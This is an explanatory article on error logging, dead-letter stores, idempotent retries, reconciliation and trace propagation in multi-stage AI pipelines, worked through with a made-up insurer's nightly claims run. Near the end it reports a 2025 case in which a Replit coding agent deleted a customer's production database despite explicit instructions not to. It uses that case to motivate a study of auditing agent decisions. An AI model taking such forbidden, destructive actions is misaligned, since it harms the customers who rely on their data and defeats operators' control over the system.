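# Incident reporting and error logging in multi-stage automated AI systems

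## Pipelines, errors and incidents: the basic terms

Error logging is the practice of storing time-stamped records of what a computer system did, so that people can later find out what went wrong. Incident reporting is the practice of alerting people who can act, such as an on-call engineer, a manager, a customer or a regulator, to a harmful or dangerous event. Both practices are much older than language models, but they must now work for systems in which a language model does part of the work and passes its result directly to another program, often with nobody watching.

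A multi-stage automated AI system is a *pipeline*, a chain of automated processing steps, called *stages*, in which each stage's output is the next stage's input. Some stages may be AI agents, which are language models that choose their own next actions and call other programs as tools. A *record* is one item of work that passes through the stages, such as a document or a claim.

### A night of insurance claims

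Take an invented insurer that processes 10,000 claims every night in five stages:

1. **Scan** turns a photographed or posted document into text.
2. **Extraction** has a language model read the text and fill in fields: name, policy number, date, amount.
3. **Policy lookup** is an ordinary program that fetches the terms of the policy from a database.
4. **Draft decision** has a language model compare the claim with the terms and propose a payment or a refusal.
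5. **Posting** writes the decision into the ledger, from which letters and bank transfers go out in the morning.

Claim 4417 is for a burst pipe. The plumber charged €1,840 and printed the total in the continental European format, as "1.840,00". The extraction stage reads the period as a decimal point and passes on €1.84. The policy lookup stage finds the right policy, under which the customer pays the first €250 of any loss. The draft decision stage proposes a refusal because €1.84 is less than €250, and the posting stage records the refusal in the ledger. Every stage finishes on time, and nothing crashes.

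### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as almost interchangeable. A *failure* is an event in which the service a component delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

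The fault behind claim 4417 is a line in the extraction instructions to treat every point as a decimal mark. It was dormant while all invoices used the English format. The plumber's invoice activated it and produced an error, the value 1.84 in the amount field. Extraction failed when it passed that value on. For the downstream stages, that failure is an external fault. Policy lookup doesn't use the amount, so the error doesn't affect it. Draft decision does use the amount, and wrongly refuses the claim. The pipeline as a whole fails only when its output to the ledger is wrong. Many errors don't cause a pipeline failure. If the policy had lapsed a month before the pipe burst, for example, a refusal would have been correct whatever the amount.

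The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault means that somebody has to decide where the cause lies. Two engineers may disagree, with one blaming the instruction and the other blaming the lack of any check that a burst pipe costs more than two euros. People can also disagree about failures, because Avižienis and colleagues measure a failure against what the system is for, and a written specification may describe that purpose incorrectly. If the specification of the extraction stage required it to read points as decimal marks, the stage met its specification, but the customer still got a refusal.

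### Logs, signals and silence

OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introductory guide of an open-source project for collecting logs, metrics and traces, defines a *log* as a time-stamped message that a service emits. The log entry for claim 4417 might read "02:14:07, extraction, claim 4417, success, amount 1.84". A *metric* aggregates numbers over a period, for example an extraction error rate of 0% for the night. A *span* covers one timed operation, such as the call to the language model. A *trace* joins all the spans of a single request, so the trace of claim 4417 would show the scanned "1.840,00" and the extracted 1.84 a few lines apart. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large services, defines an *alert* as a notification meant for a human reader, which arrives in a ticket queue, an inbox or a pager. An alert might prompt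 someone to open the trace, but claim 4417 sets off none because its log entry reads "success".

A failure is *signalled* when the failing component reports it. If policy lookup had timed out on claim 4417 and returned an error status, its failure would have been signalled. Extraction's failure was *unsignalled* because it returned a success status with wrong content. Signals come from a mechanism that checks the output, and Avižienis and colleagues note that this mechanism can itself miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. For example, a rule that flags every amount below €5 would have caught the plumber's invoice, but it would also hold up a correct claim for a €4 parking fee.

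A failure is *silent* if no usable signal of it reaches a person, whether or not a component signalled it. For example, if the policy lookup stage times out and logs the error, but the draft decision stage continues with standard terms and nobody reads the log, the failure is silent. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) applies nearly the same test to an assistant system in daily use. Avižienis and colleagues use the term differently, to mean that a component delivers no output at all.

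The terms above apply whether or not anyone is harmed. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its limits, though the exact definition varies by law. If the refusal letter goes out and the customer cannot pay the plumber, that is an incident. If a clerk reviewing refusals sees a burst pipe valued at €1.84 and stops the letter, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The fault is the same in both cases, so the insurer can learn as much about its extraction instructions from the near miss as from the incident.

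### One per cent, five times

Suppose each stage spoils 1% of the claims without any signal. (The figure is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.) A claim comes out right only if all five stages leave it intact, and the chance of that is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

About 9,510 claims end up correct and about 490 end up wrong. The scan stage gets 100 wrong, extraction gets 99 of the 9,900 still correct wrong, and the last three stages add about 98, 97 and 96. With twenty stages, about 1,820 claims would be wrong.

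Multiplying in this way assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that a stage is equally likely to spoil a claim whether or not another stage has spoiled it. It also assumes that no later stage repairs the damage. Independence is doubtful, since a crumpled, handwritten form is hard both to scan and to extract from. Without repairs, the number of wrong claims could range from 100, if all five stages spoil the same claims, to 500, if no two stages spoil the same one. The independent figure of 490 is therefore close to the worst case, and overlap between the stages could make the true number much lower.

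Dependence between *claims* causes more trouble. If claims go wrong independently of one another, the number of wrong claims on most nights is within about 45 of the average. Now suppose extraction's 1% error rate comes entirely from one night in a hundred, when a bad edit to its instructions spoils every claim. The long-run average is still 490, but ninety-nine nights have about 394 wrong claims and the hundredth has 10,000. An insurer that measured its error rate only on an ordinary night would miss this risk. Wu describes a similar edit, an automated change that disabled a new check in eight scripts at once while every test passed. Requests can also make each other fail. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 evaluation agents in parallel through a gateway, a program that forwards requests to several model providers. After a brief provider error, all 100 retried at the same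 fixed interval and overloaded the provider again on each attempt, and 25% of the requests failed permanently.

Dependence also weakens checking. A second reader whose errors are independent of the first's might miss 10 of 100 wrong amounts. But if it is the same model with the same instruction about decimal points, every claim like 4417 gets through. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a shared cause *related*, and the failures that follow from indistinguishable errors *common-mode failures*.

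### What a success status shows

Stages often exchange data over HTTP, the protocol of the web, in which every reply carries a three-digit status code. Codes in the 500s mean a server error, and 200 means success. According to MDN's *HTTP response status codes*, a code indicates whether a specific request was completed. The HTTP standard defines codes in the 200s as meaning that the server received, understood and accepted the request (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022, *2xx Successful*). They don't indicate whether the content is true. The extraction stage received the text of claim 4417, accepted it and answered, so its 200 was accurate under the standard.

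The code can be even less informative with language models, because many of them send their answer in pieces as they generate it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its developer documentation that an error can occur in such a stream after the server has sent the 200. A stage that checked only the code could then treat an incomplete answer as complete.

According to Google's chapter, explicit errors, such as a 500, are easy to catch at the load balancer, the machine that spreads requests over the servers, but only end-to-end tests can catch implicit errors, such as a 200 with the wrong content. At the insurer, such a test would submit an invoice with a known total of €1,840 and check what is recorded in the ledger.

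Pandey and Singh found an implicit error of this sort in the same gateway tests. Two processes serving one conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back. The second write overwrote the first, so turns of the conversation were lost. Every request returned a success status (200), and response times and error rates did not change. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they happened to be running a benchmark that scores how well a model keeps to its persona. They conclude that the most severe failures in this kind of software are the ones that return a success status. Two of the five entries in their catalogue are failures of this kind, which shows that such failures occur but not how common they are.

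*Liveness probes*, automatic checks of whether a program still responds, have a related weakness. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) point out that a probe cannot distinguish a correct response from an incorrect one when both return 200, the HTTP status code for success. They add that in a long chain, an outdated entry that an agent reads from its memory at step 3 may show up as a failure only at step 18. The paper is a design proposal, and the step numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

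### Gray failure

Engineers of large cloud services knew this problem before language models arrived. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In one type, a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network. The management software responsible for finding dead machines did not detect the problem because it relied on heartbeats, small "still running" messages, which reached it by a local route that avoided the broken network connection. Recovery began only after a customer complained.

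Their model has four parts. An *app* is whatever uses the system: a program, a user, an operator. Inside the system an *observer* gathers information about its health, and a *reactor* restarts or reroutes things on the strength of what the observer finds. *Differential observability* is the situation in which app and observer see different things. A system is in *gray failure* when at least one app finds it unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. The reactor then does nothing, since it acts only on the observer's view. With the customer as the app and the insurer's dashboard as the observer, the four possible combinations look like this:

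| Customer's view | Dashboard's view | Reading in Huang and colleagues | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | healthy | no failure, or a latent one | a correct payment goes out |
| unhealthy | healthy | gray failure | claim 4417: a wrong refusal, error rate 0% |
| healthy | unhealthy | early warning, or a false alarm | lookup slows at 2 a.m. and staff fix it before morning |
| unhealthy | unhealthy | open failure, such as a crash | the pipeline stops, no letters go out, a pager rings |

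A system can move through these states over time. A memory leak is latent at first. It then slows the service for users while the observer still registers the program as running, and finally it crashes the program, which both the users and the observer detect.

Adding spare components, the usual remedy for breakdowns, can make gray failure worse because each one could also fail this way. In a data-centre network with *n* core switches, a request that fans out to *m* servers crosses any particular switch with probability 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ, which is 99.7% for 4 switches and 20 servers. One switch that randomly drops data therefore delays nearly every request, and the network does not route traffic around it as it would around a dead switch.

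Huang and colleagues write, from their experience at Microsoft, that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they give no count. Their definition also fits the insurer imperfectly, because it requires someone to suffer from the failure and notice it. A customer whose claim the pipeline overpays by €500 may never notice, or may keep quiet. The system then looks healthy both to the customer and on the dashboard, which puts the claim in the top row of the table. It is still a failure by the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, since the payment was wrong. A plausible wrong number is easier to miss than a frozen screen, and some of the 490 wrong claims will be of this kind.

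### From the error to someone who can act

For the insurer to put claim 4417 right and repair the instruction behind it, six things have to happen:

1. **Record.** Extraction stores what it received and what it returned.
2. **Link.** The entry carries the claim number, so that an engineer can join it to the entries of the other stages.
3. **Notice.** A check, a clerk or the customer spots that something is wrong.
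4. **Attribute.** An engineer traces the refusal to extraction, although draft decision produced it.
5. **Escalate.** The engineer tells someone with the authority to stop the posting run, reopen the other refusals with continental invoices and write to the customers.
6. **Report outside.** Where the harm is serious, or other companies run the same software, the news goes to a regulator or a public database.

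The calculation used for the claims also applies to this path. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 53 in 100 errors would reach the end. A customer who knows what the plumber charged can start the process at the third step by telephoning the insurer. She cannot see the log, so someone at the insurer still has to find the entry for claim 4417 and work out how many other customers got the same letter.

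## Error messages for each record

Programs often send a stage many records at once, as a *job* or *batch*. The insurer could put a night's 10,000 claims into one file, submit it to a language model provider for extraction, and collect the results a few hours later. The provider reports a status for the whole job, which reveals little about any single claim.

Salesforce's *Handle Failed Records in Batches*, a guide for users of the company's customer database, warns that a batch can have the state "Completed" even if every record in it failed. A batch in the state "Failed" may also contain records that succeeded, and Salesforce does not undo those when others fail. An operator who sees "Failed" and resubmits the whole file may therefore process some records twice.

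Salesforce tells users to check a success field on every row of the results. In its sample, two records succeed and the third fails with the code REQUIRED_FIELD_MISSING and the name of the missing field, LastName. The failed row has no identifier, so the user finds the matching input by counting rows, which works because Salesforce returns results in the order of submission.

### Batch interfaces for language models

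OpenAI and Anthropic both process batches within 24 hours at half the normal price. In OpenAI's interface, each line of the input file is one request with a *custom_id*, an identifier the customer chooses. The insurer would use the claim number.

OpenAI's technical reference, *Batches*, lists eight possible statuses for a job, two of which are easy to misread. According to the accompanying guide, *Batch API*, "failed" means the input file did not pass validation, so the job never began. "Completed" means the results are ready, but they can include failed requests.

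For more detail, the insurer has to look further into the batch object, the data that OpenAI returns about the job. It contains counts of total, completed and failed requests, and points to an output file with a line for each successful request and an error file covering the failed ones. The object also lists errors in the input file, with fields for a code, a readable message, a line number and the name of the parameter that caused the error. If line 312 had an invalid setting, the entry could identify both, but the insurer would need its own copy of the file to see which claim was on that line.

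When a job runs out of time, OpenAI cancels the unfinished requests and writes each one to the error file. Each entry includes the request's custom_id, the code "batch_expired", which a program can act on, and a one-sentence explanation for human readers.

Anthropic's interface has no status for the success or failure of a whole job, which simply ends. Anthropic's *Batch processing* lists four result types for the individual requests:

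| Result type | What happened | What the insurer should do with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| succeeded | The model returned a message | Check why the model stopped, then pass the result on |
| errored | The request was invalid, or the server had an error | Correct an invalid request; resend the claim unchanged after a server error |
| canceled | Someone cancelled the job before the claim reached the model | Resend it if the insurer still needs the result |
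| expired | The 24 hours ran out before the claim reached the model | Resend it |

A result marked "succeeded" may not contain a usable answer. If the model refuses a request, Anthropic returns a succeeded result with the stop reason "refusal". A request that uses tools can also succeed with the stop reason "pause_turn", which means the model had not finished and the customer must send a follow-up request to continue. A stage that checks only the result type would pass both on as finished extractions.

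According to Anthropic's *Batches*, the running counts for all four result types stay at zero until the entire batch has ended. Until then, a dashboard that displays these counts will show "0 errored" even if half the claims have already failed.

### What a useful error contains

Take claim 5120, for a stolen bicycle. The draft decision stage has approved a payment of €640. The posting stage sends the payment to the ledger and gets no reply. A useless error would be:

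"Error: processing failed. Please try again later."

Nobody can tell from this which claim or which stage failed. The advice is also risky, because the ledger may have made the payment before the connection dropped. A useful error for the same failure has eight fields:

| Field | Error for claim 5120 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | Claim 5120 | Finding the customer and the documents |
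| Stage | Posting | Finding the team and the program responsible |
| Code | LEDGER_TIMEOUT | Letting a program count, sort and route errors |
| Message | The ledger did not confirm the €640 payment within 30 seconds. It may have paid. | Telling a clerk what happened |
| Original cause | Connection to the ledger database lost after sending | Pointing the engineer to the network instead of the claim |
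| Input version | Second draft decision, 02:31 | Showing which decision posting tried to write |
| Attempt | 3 of 3 | Showing that automatic retries have run out |
| Safe to retry? | Only with the same payment token | Preventing a second payment |

The last field records whether a retry is safe, which is separate from whether it could succeed. Resending a claim that lacks a date is harmless but pointless, since the date will still be missing. Resending the payment for claim 5120 is dangerous because it may well work.

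The input version matters when people repair claims while the pipeline is running. If a clerk rescans a blurred invoice between the second and third attempts, an engineer needs to know which scan the error refers to. The original cause is easy to lose because each layer of software can replace the error it receives with a vaguer one.

None of the batch interfaces above supplies all eight fields, so the insurer's own programs have to add the rest. Apache Kafka's *KIP 298 Error Handling in Connect* comes closer. Kafka is open-source software that passes messages between programs, and its Connect component moves data in and out of it. The design, released with Kafka 2.0, can attach ten labels to a failed message, including the message's original position, the stage, the error's type and text, and the *stack trace* (the chain of program calls that led to the error). The labels are off by default,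 and they don't include an attempt number or indicate whether a retry is safe.

### When the identifier is missing

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic guarantees that results come back in the order of submission, so the custom_id is the only reliable way to match an answer to its input. In *Batch API custom_id does not support UUID?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, several users describe losing it. One user got every custom_id back in a test of about 30 requests, then submitted about 25,000 and had to cancel the job at about 7,000 because of a billing limit. The answers were valid, but every custom_id was empty, even for requests that had worked in the test. Another user cancelled a job of 50,000 requests after roughly 4,200 successes and found the same thing.

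Cancellation may not be the cause, since a third user got an empty identifier from a completed job with a single request. The reports are unverified and date from the time of GPT-3.5, and according to OpenAI's current guide, every line of the output file will include a custom_id. The reports still show how much the matching of results to requests depends on that one field. If the insurer's extraction stage lost it, staff might be able to match results to claims using the policy numbers in the extracted text. At the draft decision stage, they would have thousands of lines such as "refuse, below excess" and could not tell whose claims to refuse.

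### Setting failed records aside

A stage that cannot process a claim can either stop or skip the claim and continue. Kafka Connect stops by default, so one bad claim would hold up the thousands behind it. An operator can instead set it to tolerate all errors. If the operator changes nothing else, Connect skips the claim without logging the error, and the only sign is a higher count of skipped records.

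A *dead-letter store*, or dead-letter queue, is a middle way. It holds the records that a stage could not process, ideally with their errors, while the others proceed. MongoDB's *Error handling strategies*, a guide to connecting the company's database to Kafka, recommends it as a starting point for most deployments. At the insurer it would work like this:

1. **Take.** Posting takes claim 5120 from a queue. The queue locks the claim but keeps it until posting confirms that it has finished.
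2. **Retry.** If posting fails, it waits and tries again.
3. **Set aside.** After a fixed number of attempts, the queue moves the claim to the dead-letter store.
4. **Continue.** Posting carries on with the other claims.
5. **Diagnose.** An alarm alerts an engineer, who reads the error and repairs the claim, the program or the connection.
6. **Replay.** The engineer sends the claim back to the original queue, and posting processes it again.

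The waits between retries in the second step should vary. When an operator turns retries on, Kafka Connect waits 300 milliseconds at first and then longer each time, up to a minute by default. At that limit it adds a random variation so that many failed operations do not all retry at once. Pandey and Singh ran evaluation agents without this variation, and the synchronised retries kept overloading the provider.

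The number of attempts to allow before moving a message to the dead-letter queue is a matter of judgement. Microsoft's *Service Bus dead-letter queues*, which covers Azure's message queues, gives a default of ten. Amazon's equivalent guide, *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS*, advises customers to allow enough retries, because with a limit of one, a single failure sends a message to the dead-letter queue.

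The store's usefulness depends on the errors recorded in it. When a message in Microsoft's queue runs out of delivery attempts, the queue records the reason "MaxDeliveryCountExceeded", which doesn't explain why the attempts failed. An application can also move a message to the store itself, and Microsoft recommends that it then give the type of error as the reason and the stack trace as the description. Sometimes the application doesn't know which record to move. Kafka's designers left errors in the final write to the destination out of their dead-letter queue because a connector may write many records together, and a single error then doesn't show which record caused it. Posting would face the same problem if it wrote 500 decisions to the ledger in one call and got one error back.

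Setting a record aside also changes the order in which the system processes events, and AWS warns against dead-letter queues where exact order matters. Suppose a customer files a claim and withdraws it an hour later. If the system sets the claim aside but processes the withdrawal, a later replay could pay the withdrawn claim.

### Retries that act twice

If the ledger paid claim 5120 before the connection dropped, a retry could pay the customer €1,280 instead of €640. If the ledger did not pay and posting makes no further attempt, she gets nothing. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that performing an action exactly once is harder than performing it at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives.

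The usual remedy is *idempotency*, the property that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. Posting attaches a token to the payment, such as "5120-payment". The first time the ledger receives this token, it pays and stores its reply. If the token arrives again, the ledger returns the stored reply without paying again. AWS's developer documentation describes nearly the same case, in which a payment succeeds, the client never receives the response, and a retry safely returns the saved one. Google's *Request identification* recommends such identifiers for auditing as well.

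The token must stay the same across attempts. According to AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS*, a replayed message gets a new message ID. If posting built its token from the message ID, the ledger would treat every replay as a new payment. A token built from the claim number and the approved decision avoids this.

A duplicate can occur even when the payment succeeded. Microsoft warns that if a program closes its connection before confirming that it has finished with a message, the queue later delivers the message again. Without tokens, posting could pay €640 on each of ten deliveries. The claim would then go to the dead-letter store as a failure, and an engineer who replayed it would cause an eleventh payment.

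Repeated calls to a language model cost money too, and the second answer may differ from the first. In *Batch API with o3-deep-research spawning duplicates*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that a batch with a single request to a web research model produced three complete answers. All three were billed, so the user paid about $5.43 instead of $1.81. The second run started almost four minutes before the first had finished, so it was not a retry after a failure. The batch object showed no completed and no failed requests, so a customer who relied on those counts would have noticed the duplicates only on the bill. Nothing in the three answers linked them to the batch. OpenAI had not confirmed the fault in the thread.

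### Stores nobody reads

Someone needs to check the messages in a dead-letter store. Feldman, in *(Cross-Post) Centralized Dead Letter Queue with Azure Service Bus*, points out that each queue has its own store, so monitoring gets harder as the number of queues grows. In a 2023 question listed in Microsoft's *745 questions with Azure Service Bus tags*, an operator with 20 to 30 queues in production described having dead letters in some of them but no information about those messages, not even when they had arrived.

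Microsoft's store keeps unread records until someone removes them, so they pile up. AWS deletes them after a set period, which on its standard queues starts when the message first enters the main queue. Suppose the insurer sets this period to four days. A claim that waits one day in the main queue and moves to the store on Friday evening disappears on Monday evening. If Monday is a public holiday, nobody will have seen it. AWS advises setting a longer period for the store than for the main queue, and offers alarms that go off when any message arrives in the store.

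OpenAI deletes batch output and error files after 30 days by default, and Anthropic's batch results are available for 29 days after the customer creates the batch. An insurer that may need to investigate a complaint two months later must copy the errors into its own log before they expire.

### Counting the claims

Dead-letter stores and error files contain only the failures that some program recorded. To find claims that have dropped out without any error, the insurer has to compare what it submitted with what came back, a check known as *reconciliation*. Suppose that it submits 10,000 claims for extraction and finds 9,700 successes, 180 failures and 70 expired requests:

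9,700 + 180 + 70 = 9,950

10,000 − 9,950 = 50

Fifty claims are unaccounted for. They aren't in any error file, so they won't be retried, and the customers will get neither a payment nor a refusal they could dispute.

The totals show that claims are missing. To identify them, the insurer takes the list of 10,000 claim numbers it submitted and crosses off every number that appears in the results. This also reveals duplicates, which totals can hide. If 30 claims appear twice among the 9,700 successes, only 9,670 different claims have succeeded, and 80 are missing instead of 50. Before resubmitting the missing claims, the insurer should check whether a later stage has already acted on any of them.

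The counts must come from the result files themselves, because users of OpenAI's interface have repeatedly found that the job summary disagrees with the files:

- In *Batch API shows "2000 completed, 0 failed"*, a user submitted 2,000 requests and received 1,994 results. The other six were in the error file with a status code of 0 and no error message. A second user had one such case among 200 requests in November 2025.
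- In *Batch API shows incorrect number of failed responses*, the summary gave 27,326 completed and none failed, while about 5,000 of the requests were in the error file with server errors. The user saw the same pattern in more than 20 submissions.
- In *Inconsistent Number of Entries in JSONL Files from OpenAI Batch API*, several output files had between 194 and 199 lines instead of 200. Another user listed eleven jobs from May and June 2025 that were each missing one or two results.

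The largest gap was on Microsoft's hosted version of the service. *OpenAI Batch API ends with only 5% lines completed* (D-ENGRAVER, 2025) describes a job of 6,868 lines that completed after about ten minutes with 307 lines of output and an empty error file. A program that relied on the "completed" status would have treated those 307 results as the whole job. These are all customers' accounts, and people post when something breaks, so they don't show how often this happens.

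Reconciliation takes little enough computing to run after every stage, and the insurer should run it before posting begins, so that it can still process any missing claims that night. Reconciliation finds missing and duplicate claims, but it does not check whether a claim's content is correct. Claim 4417, which lists €1.84 for a burst pipe, would still count among the 9,700 successes.

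## Traces that follow a record across stages

Reconciliation can show that claim 4417 went in and came out, but not why it was refused. To find out why, an engineer needs the log entries from all five stages together and in order, with each operation linked to the one that started it. A trace provides this if every operation writes a span and every handoff passes on an identifier.

### How a trace is built

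At intake, the scan stage generates a random trace identifier for claim 4417 and opens the first span. Every later operation opens its own span, which holds the trace identifier, a span identifier, a start time and the identifier of its *parent*, the span that started it. When the operation finishes, it adds an end time and a status. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that parent links, unlike a flat list of events, preserve which operation led to which.

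Different programs on different machines write these spans, so the identifiers have to travel with the work. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that sets standards for the web, defines a header for this purpose, a line of metadata that accompanies an HTTP request. Its example looks like this:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

| Part | Meaning |
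|---|---|
| 00 | Version of the format |
| 0af7…319c | Trace identifier, the same for the whole run |
| b7ad…3331 | Identifier of the sender's span, which becomes the parent of the receiver's |
| 01 | Flags; at present only one, which indicates whether the sender may have recorded the request |

A stage that receives the header must send it on with its own requests. It keeps the trace identifier and puts its own span in the parent's place. If each of the insurer's stages hands the claim to the next, the trace of claim 4417 comes out as a tree:

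```
scan                      02:13:55-02:14:01  ok  text "1.840,00"
└─ extraction             02:14:01-02:14:07  ok  amount 1.84
   ├─ model call          02:14:02-02:14:06  ok
   └─ policy lookup       02:14:07-02:14:08  ok  excess 250
      └─ draft decision   02:14:08-02:14:14  ok  refuse
         ├─ model call    02:14:09-02:14:13  ok
         └─ posting       02:14:14-02:14:15  ok  refusal recorded
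```

Every status is "ok", and yet an engineer who reads down the right-hand column can see the amount change between scan and extraction.

### When a handoff drops the identifier

Suppose policy lookup passes claims to draft decision through an old queue that strips the header. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*, part of the documentation of an open-source toolkit for connecting services, describes what that toolkit does with a request that has no trace identifier: it creates a new one. At the insurer, claim 4417 would then have two traces:

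```
Trace A   scan > extraction > policy lookup    all ok
Trace B   draft decision > posting             all ok
```

An engineer who starts from the refusal letter finds trace B, in which the draft decision stage received €1.84 and correctly refused it. The text of the invoice is in trace A, which trace B does not link to. Neither trace contains an error, but the insurer could detect the break by checking that every trace has all five stages. A damaged header has much the same effect, because W3C requires programs to ignore a header with an invalid trace identifier.

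If the trace context is missing, the claim number is the obvious fallback. In *The Two-Ledger Model*, a proposal for working out what each business transaction costs in AI, Acharya (2026) matches spans that lack trace context by a business key, such as an order or case number, and as a last resort by probability. In his simulation, this design still assigned more than 99% of costs to a transaction when no trace context got through. The data were synthetic, and assigning costs is easier than reconstructing the order of events. A claim number also doesn't distinguish between runs, so if the pipeline processes a claim twice, a search by number returns both runs mixed together.

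The insurer has to do this kind of matching when it uses a batch interface, because a header on the upload covers the whole file of 10,000 claims. The extraction stage therefore has to store each claim's trace identifier beside its custom_id and restore the identifier when the results come back.

In the multi-agent monitoring product described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026), each agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. The IBM team behind the product notes that passing the trace context between agents would make this direct. The tool llmmas-otel, described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026), does this by putting the context inside the message and restoring it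 on receipt. It writes one span for sending and another for receiving. Each span includes a short preview of the text and a *hash*, a fingerprint that changes if a single character does, so if the two hashes differ, the message changed on the way.

Seyedghorban and colleagues used these traces to compare normal runs with disturbed ones. They delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together, on 30 tasks with five runs each. The whole run took 59 seconds longer on average, though the median increase was 6.6 seconds. Agents act differently on every run, so part of the extra time may be ordinary variation.

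### A shared vocabulary for model calls

Joined spans are still hard to search if one stage names an attribute "model" and another names the same attribute "llm_name". OpenTelemetry therefore publishes *semantic conventions*, which are agreed names for spans and their attributes, including a set for generative AI.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers a call to a model that produces an answer or requests a tool. The span's name combines the operation and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and invoking an agent, and lists standard operation names, including one for running a tool. Each attribute has a requirement level. If the insurer ran extraction as an agent, its span for claim 4417 might contain the following:

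| Attribute | Level | Value for claim 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Required | invoke_agent |
| Provider | Required | openai |
| Error type | Required if the operation ended in an error | absent |
| Reason the model stopped | Recommended | stop |
| Input and output tokens | Recommended | 1,150 and 60 |
| Instructions to the model | Opt-in | absent |
| Messages sent to the model | Opt-in | absent |

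Models read and write in word fragments called tokens, and providers charge by the token. With only the required and recommended attributes, an engineer can see how much the call cost and that it ended normally, but not the invoice text or the instruction about decimal points. The values in the right-hand column of the span tree above appear only if the insurer turns on the opt-in attributes or adds its own fields.

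The conventions are unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database vendor that tracks the changes, reports that their status was still "Development" in May 2026, after a series of releases had each changed them. One release replaced the attribute for the provider's name with a new one. The conventions have moved to a separate repository for generative AI, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and found no official release there by 21 August. Acharya's November 2026 manuscript also gives the status as "Development".

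Renaming an attribute can cause a silent failure. If the insurer updates the tracing library of one stage, a search for the old name finds nothing from that stage, and a chart of its errors drops to zero. To limit this, OpenTelemetry asks that existing libraries keep the old names as the default and offer the new ones through a setting. Two stages of one pipeline can therefore use different names for the same attribute for a long time.

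### Whether a trace explains a decision

In July 2025 a coding assistant on the platform Replit deleted a customer's production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. It was clear that the agent had deleted the database, but harder to establish who had authorised the deletion and under which rule. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the case to motivate a pilot study of what an investigator can recover from an agent's trace.

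He examined six trace formats: Amazon's Bedrock Agents, the monitoring service LangSmith, Anthropic's tool use, OpenAI's toolkit for agents, the OpenTelemetry conventions as used by Google's agent platform, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. For each format, he ran one example trace through a program that sorts the trace's contents into seven properties of a decision. The program rates each property as fully recoverable, partly recoverable, absent, or *opaque*, meaning the information exists but an outsider cannot inspect it.

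| Property | Question about claim 4417 | Result in the six formats |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What did draft decision receive? | 5 full, 1 partial |
| Policy basis | Which rule did it apply? | 3 full, 3 absent |
| Operator identity | On whose behalf did it act? | 5 full, 1 absent |
| Authorisation | Was it allowed to refuse claims? | 5 full, 1 absent |
| Reasoning | Why did the model choose refusal? | 6 opaque |
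| Action | What did it do? | 6 full |
| State afterwards | What did the ledger contain then? | 3 full, 1 partial, 2 absent |

If a partial result counts as half, Bedrock and OpenAI score 85.7% on the seven properties, LangSmith and Anthropic 71.4%, and OpenTelemetry and MCP 42.9%. Solozobov's reconstruction of the Replit incident from public reports also scores 42.9%. The action is recoverable, but the rule and authorisation are absent.

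Solozobov stresses that these percentages do not rank the vendors. Each format is represented by one hand-made demonstration that came with his own program, and he alone did the classifying. Bedrock's example gets full marks for the policy basis because it includes a step that names the policy "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, the rating would have been "absent". The result for reasoning is nearly built into the study, since the protocol assigns model reasoning to the opaque class in every format.

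The pilot shows that a trace can record an action in full and still omit the rule behind it. Fixing this takes little work. If the extraction stage writes the version of its instructions into every span, an engineer who finds one misread invoice can list every other claim processed under the same version.

### When only the final text survives

Sometimes the trace is unavailable, for example when a lawyer has only the refusal letter that a customer forwarded, or when a company that ran one of the agents has deleted its logs. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could then recover from the final text which agent wrote which passage.

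Their method is a form of watermarking, and the agents have to apply it while they write:

1. **Assign.** Each agent gets a secret key, and the auditor holds a register of all the keys.
2. **Mark.** At every token, a model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The agent's key shifts these probabilities slightly, in a pattern that readers don't notice.
3. **Score.** The auditor measures how well each token fits each key and averages the scores over a sliding window of 64 tokens.
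4. **Divide.** Where the best-fitting key changes, the auditor places a boundary between two agents.

With four to six agents in three arrangements, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that had to guess from the text alone stayed below 33%. Existing watermarks with one key for each agent reached 74% to 84%, so much of the benefit comes from watermarking in general rather than this particular method. The watermarks had no measurable effect on the agents' scores in arithmetic and school mathematics, but with 100 problems in each test, a small loss could have gone undetected.

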